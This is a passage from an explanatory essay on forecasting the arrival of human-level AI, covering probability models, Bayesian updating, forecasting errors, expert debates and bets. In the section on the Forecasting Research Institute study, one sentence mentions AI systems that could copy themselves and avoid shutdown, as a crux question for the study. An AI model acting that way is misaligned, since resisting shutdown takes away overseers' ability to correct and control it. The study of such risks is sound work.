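None of this proves that a machine can learn everything people do, as Guerzhoy notes. A proof that it can't would still be a strong argument that human-level AI is centuries away, or that learning from examples of behaviour will never produce it. Such a proof would not exclude other routes, such as copying the structure of a brain, because Ingenia has data only on what people do, not on what happens in their brains.

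## Combining the answers into one estimate

A short calculation can combine a reader's opinions on the three questions discussed so far into a probability that human-level AI arrives by any given date. The questions are whether present methods can reach human level, how much is missing if they can't, and whether people have an ingredient that computers can never supply. The inputs below are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with. The calculation is most useful for working out what someone has to believe to forecast "centuries".

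### Three cases

In the refinement case, developers reach human level by improving present methods. In the discovery case, present methods lack one or more ingredients, and human-level AI can't arrive until researchers find them all. In the barrier case, ordinary cognitive work needs a non-computable or infeasible ingredient, so computers never reach human level.

Give each case a weight, so that the three weights add up to 100%. Then

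chance by a given date = (weight of refinement × chance by that date if refinement is enough) + (weight of discovery × chance by that date if discoveries are needed)

The barrier case adds nothing to the estimate, which is slightly too harsh because an infeasible ingredient might become feasible, or engineers might build some device other than a computer. The weight on this case serves much the same purpose as the 10% Cotra set aside for the possibility that none of her anchors would be enough.

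For the refinement case, suppose the chance is 90% by the end of 2050 and close to 100% within a century. Extrapolated trends mostly gave dates before 2040, so 90% leaves some room for a long slowdown.

### Counting the missing insights

The discovery case needs a model of how long discoveries take. The simplest treats them like radioactive decays, which happen at random but at a steady average rate. Let m be the average number of years between insights, k the number still missing, and x = t/m the number of insights to expect in t years. The chance that exactly i insights arrive in that time is e⁻ˣxⁱ/i!. Adding this up for every i below k gives the chance that at least one is still missing, so

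chance that all k have arrived = 1 − e⁻ˣ (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!)

Suppose insights arrive once every 15 years on average and two are missing. We would then expect an average of 1.6 insights in the 24 years between the end of 2026 and the end of 2050. The chance of no insights in that time is 20% and the chance of exactly one is 32%, which leaves 48% for two or more.

| Missing insights | All found by end of 2050 | All found within a century | Even odds by |
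|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | over 99% | 2037 |
| 2 | 48% | 99% | 2052 |
| 4 | 8% | 90% | 2082 |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 35% | 2142 |
| 14 | practically zero | 1% | 2232 |

So at this rate, a median wait of about 200 years would require 14 missing insights. A single missing insight would give the same median if its average wait were about 290 years. A sceptic who expects human-level AI to take centuries because something is missing needs a reason to believe one of these, or something in between.

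The 15-year figure is a guess, but it has some historical support. *Secret sauce for intelligence* describes listing past breakthroughs, such as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and extrapolating from the list. A reader might count backpropagation (the standard way to train neural networks, widely known since 1986), the deep networks of 2012, the transformer design of 2017 that language models use, and the reasoning models of 2024. Four breakthroughs in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop is one every 17 or 18 years, though someone else could easily list two or twenty.

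### Two readers

The table applies the model to a reader who leans towards decades and to a sceptic.

| | Reader | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on refinement | 50% | 10% |
| Weight on discovery | 45% | 60% |
| Weight on a barrier | 5% | 30% |
| Missing insights in the discovery case | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of human-level AI by end of 2050 | 66% | 14% |
| Chance within a century | about 95% | 64% |

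The reader's 66% is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.475. The sceptic's 14% is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.079.

The two are 52 percentage points apart on 2050. Nearly half of that gap comes from the number of missing insights, since a sceptic who kept the same weights but thought only two were missing would be at 38%. People who argue only about whether "something is missing" therefore leave out a large part of their disagreement, because how many things are missing and how hard they are to find matter about as much.

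This sceptic doubts present methods and sees a 30% chance that computers can never do the job, but still gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2095. To get a median of centuries, the sceptic would have to assume that many more insights are needed, or raise the 30% to nearly 50%. If it rises above 50%, the chance of human-level AI never reaches 50%, so the view is better described as "probably never" than as "centuries".

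Some readers will find any exact weights arbitrary. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability doesn't distinguish the two. Its example is a die that you know has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The probability of rolling a star is 1/6 if you count only the side you know has one, and 4/6 if you also count the three that might.

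A reader who can't divide all of the probability among the cases can give a range. For example, a reader might assign 30% to refinement, 20% to discovery with two missing insights and 5% to a barrier, but have no idea how to divide the other 45%. The chance of human-level AI by 2050 is then about 37% if the remainder all goes to the barrier case and 77% if it all goes to refinement. "Between 37% and 77%" is less satisfying than "66%", but it may describe the reader's view more accurately.

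### What the steady rate hides

The model assumes that insights arrive at a constant pace. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, and AI systems now do some of the research, so the pace could rise. If it doubled to one insight every seven and a half years, the chance of finding four by 2050 would rise from 8% to 40%. The pace could also fall, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, but faster engineering may not produce deep ideas any sooner.

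The formula also assumes that the insights come one after another, with the search for each starting only once the previous one has been found. Different groups could instead search for all of them at the same time. If four separate searches each took 15 years on average, the chance that all four had succeeded by 2050 would be 41%, five times the chance if they ran one after another. The formula's assumption fits better when nobody can see the next problem until someone has solved the one before it.

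Uncertainty about the rate of insights makes a very long wait more likely. Suppose two insights are missing, and a person thinks it equally likely that insights come every 5 years or every 45 years. The chance of finding both by 2050 is 53%, close to the 48% for a fixed rate of one every 15 years. But the chance that they take more than a century rises from 1% to 17%. A model with a single fixed rate therefore greatly understates the chance of a very long wait, which is the best argument a sceptic has against the figures in the table of missing insights.

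Hanson would object to counting insights, because he thinks progress consists of many small steps. The formula can represent his view with a large k and short waits. A hundred steps that average half a year each take 50 years on average, the same as one insight with an average wait of 50 years. But the hundred steps would probably finish within about six years of that average, while the single insight could easily come after 5 years or after 115. If Hanson is right about the steps, the date depends mainly on the pace of progress, which researchers can measure, and much less on luck.

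The model also leaves out any wait for hardware and the time needed to turn an insight into a working system. *Secret sauce for intelligence* notes that this second step can take years of tinkering.

### Updating on a fallen benchmark

Weights should change according to Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The new weight on each case is its old weight times the probability that the evidence would have appeared if that case were true, scaled so that all the weights add up to 100% again.

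Take the news that an AI system scored above 60% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's release. Suppose the reader had chosen the weights above before the release, and gives such a score a 60% chance if refinement is enough and a 30% chance otherwise.

| | Refinement | Discovery | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Chance of the result in this case | 60% | 30% | 30% |
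| Product | 0.300 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Weight after | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The reader's chance of human-level AI by 2050 rises from 66% to 74%.

The sceptic thinks that developers will beat any public test they care about, whether or not their systems lack something important, and so puts the chance of the result at 60% if refinement is enough and 50% otherwise. The result therefore raises the sceptic's probability that refinement is enough only from 10% to 12%, and the probability of human-level AI by 2050 from 14% to 15%.

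The sceptic and the reader have both done the arithmetic correctly, and nobody can look up the right likelihoods. But we can check whether each is being consistent, because the likelihoods someone gives for a result also determine how far the opposite result should have moved them. On the sceptic's numbers, an unbeaten ARC-AGI-3 would have lowered the weight on refinement only from 10% to 8%. A sceptic who would have called an unbeaten test strong evidence of a missing ingredient can dismiss the high score only if they were nearly certain beforehand that some system would achieve it. Likewise, if no system had beaten the test, the reader should have lowered their weight on refinement from 50% to 36%.

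It helps to write the likelihoods down before the result is known, because afterwards almost any result looks predictable. People also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they chose their weights after hearing the score, they have already taken it into account.

### Common errors

A person can pick sensible numbers and still combine them wrongly by changing the definition partway through. For example, someone might average an early date from the Metaculus question on a "weakly general" system with the survey date for full automation of labour, and call the result a forecast for human-level AI. That average isn't a forecast of either milestone. A forecaster can catch this mistake by checking whether the same machine would meet the definition behind every number in the calculation. Sarma and colleagues point out a related problem. A system that beats people in 80% of domains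 may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%, so "80% of the way there" has no clear meaning.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when the sources rely on the same data. Suppose a survey, a forecasting site and a trend line each triple the odds of refinement. If they were independent, together they would turn even odds into 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three rest on METR's measurements, the right answer is nearer 3 to 1, or 75%. A good test is to ask how many of the forecasts would change if METR withdrew its results.

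Forecasts can also influence one another and the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Chip companies used it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon attract money and talent in the same way, which may make them come true for reasons unrelated to the original evidence.

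Sceptics are more prone to multiplying the probabilities of many doubtful steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, similarly multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions to reach 0.4%. They estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, which avoids the worst version of the mistake, treating the steps as independent. This is still very hard to do well. If the first five steps have succeeded, AI is going much better than expected, and people tend not to raise their estimates for the later steps enough. Some of the ten conditions, such as cheap and capable robots, are also unnecessary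 for human-level AI as defined here.

An estimate made by multiplying the chances of each required step is suspect if it depends on how finely somebody divides the problem. Ten steps at 70% each come to 3%, while five come to 17%. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by listing alternative routes. Ten routes with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds if the routes are independent, but a single obstacle could block all ten.

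The last error is to dismiss all sceptics because one was wrong. Hofstadter was wrong about chess, but that has no bearing on whether machines can learn a job over several months. In the model, a discovery that supplies one missing ingredient reduces the number of insights still needed from four to three, which raises the sceptic's chance of human-level AI by 2050 only from 14% to 22%. The error is easy to spot because people who make it usually name a person instead of addressing a claim. People make the same error about optimists when they cite Herbert Simon's failed forecasts as evidence against METR's data.

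### An organised attempt at agreement

People who disagree only because they have seen different evidence should agree after sharing it. The economist Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that two rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with identical probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate and that the other is rational. It also notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice.

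An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how far practice is from the theorem. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This differs from the question of when human-level AI will arrive, but many of the same disagreements lie behind both.

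The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. In about 35 moderated video calls, pairs of opponents had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. The project collected about 250 possible cruxes.

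The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

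Rosenberg and colleagues measured each crux by how much its answer should be expected to change people's estimates. For example, a person at 25% might give some event a 20% chance and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happens. They must then expect to rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, because the two estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 25%. By this measure, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would be expected to shrink a typical gap between opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, which would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place.

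Two other results matter more for the dispute about dates. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The illustrative sceptic above would give human-level AI only about a 54% chance by then, so these real sceptics were much less sceptical about AI's capabilities. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This is a disagreement between decades and centuries, but it has almost nothing to do with a missing ingredient in human thought. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly even with very capable machines, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

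A study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't show how the typical expert responds to argument, but the institute's larger 2022 tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months in that tournament and neither side materially moved the other. Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations give a somewhat more hopeful account. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise.

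### Bets

Two people who make a bet must agree in advance on what would count as being wrong. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass a demanding form of the Turing test by 2029.

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky made a more informative bet in early 2022. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. Christiano put the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, an onlooker who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one, which is significant support for his view but far from enough to settle the argument.

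A bet's odds also affect what its result shows. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would not manage eight of ten hard tasks, which range from following a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. Taken purely as a gamble, these terms make sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of success, and for Marcus if he thinks the chance is anything lower. If Brundage loses, the result will therefore be strong evidence against his confidence but weak evidence about how sceptical people ought to be.

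Someone who bets that human-level AI is centuries away won't live to collect the winnings. Even a 20-year bet ties up money, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. The usual solution is to pay the person who expects AI sooner now, and have them repay a larger sum if it hasn't arrived by the agreed date. In practice, bets can test only the predictions that each view makes about the next few years.

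### The tests RAND proposes

Sarma and colleagues propose doing the same thing on a larger scale, through regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a public record of who was right. Forecasters who did well would then get more weight on longer-range questions. Sarma and colleagues would also pay teams to look for realistic circumstances in which each of the most influential models would fail.

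They think the best evidence on whether present methods are enough will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such runs to raise benchmark scores, but they disagree about whether the resulting systems will also do well at unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, working out causes, and problems with many steps. If the systems remain unreliable at these despite a huge increase in computation, the case for a missing ingredient becomes stronger. Sarma and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to design a test that separates real generalisation from very sophisticated use of remembered examples. Without such a test, the two sides could interpret the same results differently, as they did with ARC-AGI.

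They also suggest two events that should make people abandon the assumptions behind late dates. The first is an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon is already about one working week. At the reported doubling time, it would reach two weeks around the beginning of 2027, though only at 50% success and on tidy tasks. The second is AI automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present speed, so the output of the research is better evidence than the share done by AI.

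### Observations that should change the weights

The most useful observations are ones that the three cases predict with very different probabilities, and that developers can't easily arrange.

| Observation | Case that gains |
|---|---|
| New systems do well at their first attempt on private tests, including tests of research judgment | Refinement |
| A system steadily improves at one job over several months, as a new employee does | Refinement |
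| Time horizons stop growing for two years while training computation keeps rising | Discovery |
| Benchmark scores keep rising but success on companies' own research tasks stays flat | Discovery |
| A new learning method cuts the data that systems need by a factor of 100 | Discovery, with one insight fewer still missing |
| Physicists confirm a law with non-computable outcomes, and biologists find that neurons use it | Barrier |
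| Someone proves that human behaviour, with all its actual structure, is too hard to learn | Barrier |

A stall in time horizons would be evidence against human-level AI arriving soon. Suppose a two-year stall has a 10% chance if refinement is enough and a 40% chance otherwise. A stall would then cut the reader's weight on refinement from 50% to 20%, and the chance of human-level AI by 2050 from 66% to 52%. The fall is fairly small because most of the lost weight goes to the discovery case, in which two missing insights still have a 48% chance of being found by 2050.

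If researchers found a much better learning method, it would confirm the sceptics' claim that scaling alone was not enough. It would also bring the date of human-level AI forward, because they would have one less thing to find.

The failures of AI systems can't establish that there is a barrier, because an undiscovered ingredient would explain them just as well. But each task that a computer learns to do is some evidence against a barrier. People who put a large weight on a barrier should therefore name the ordinary tasks they expect computers never to do, and lower that weight as computers learn to do them.
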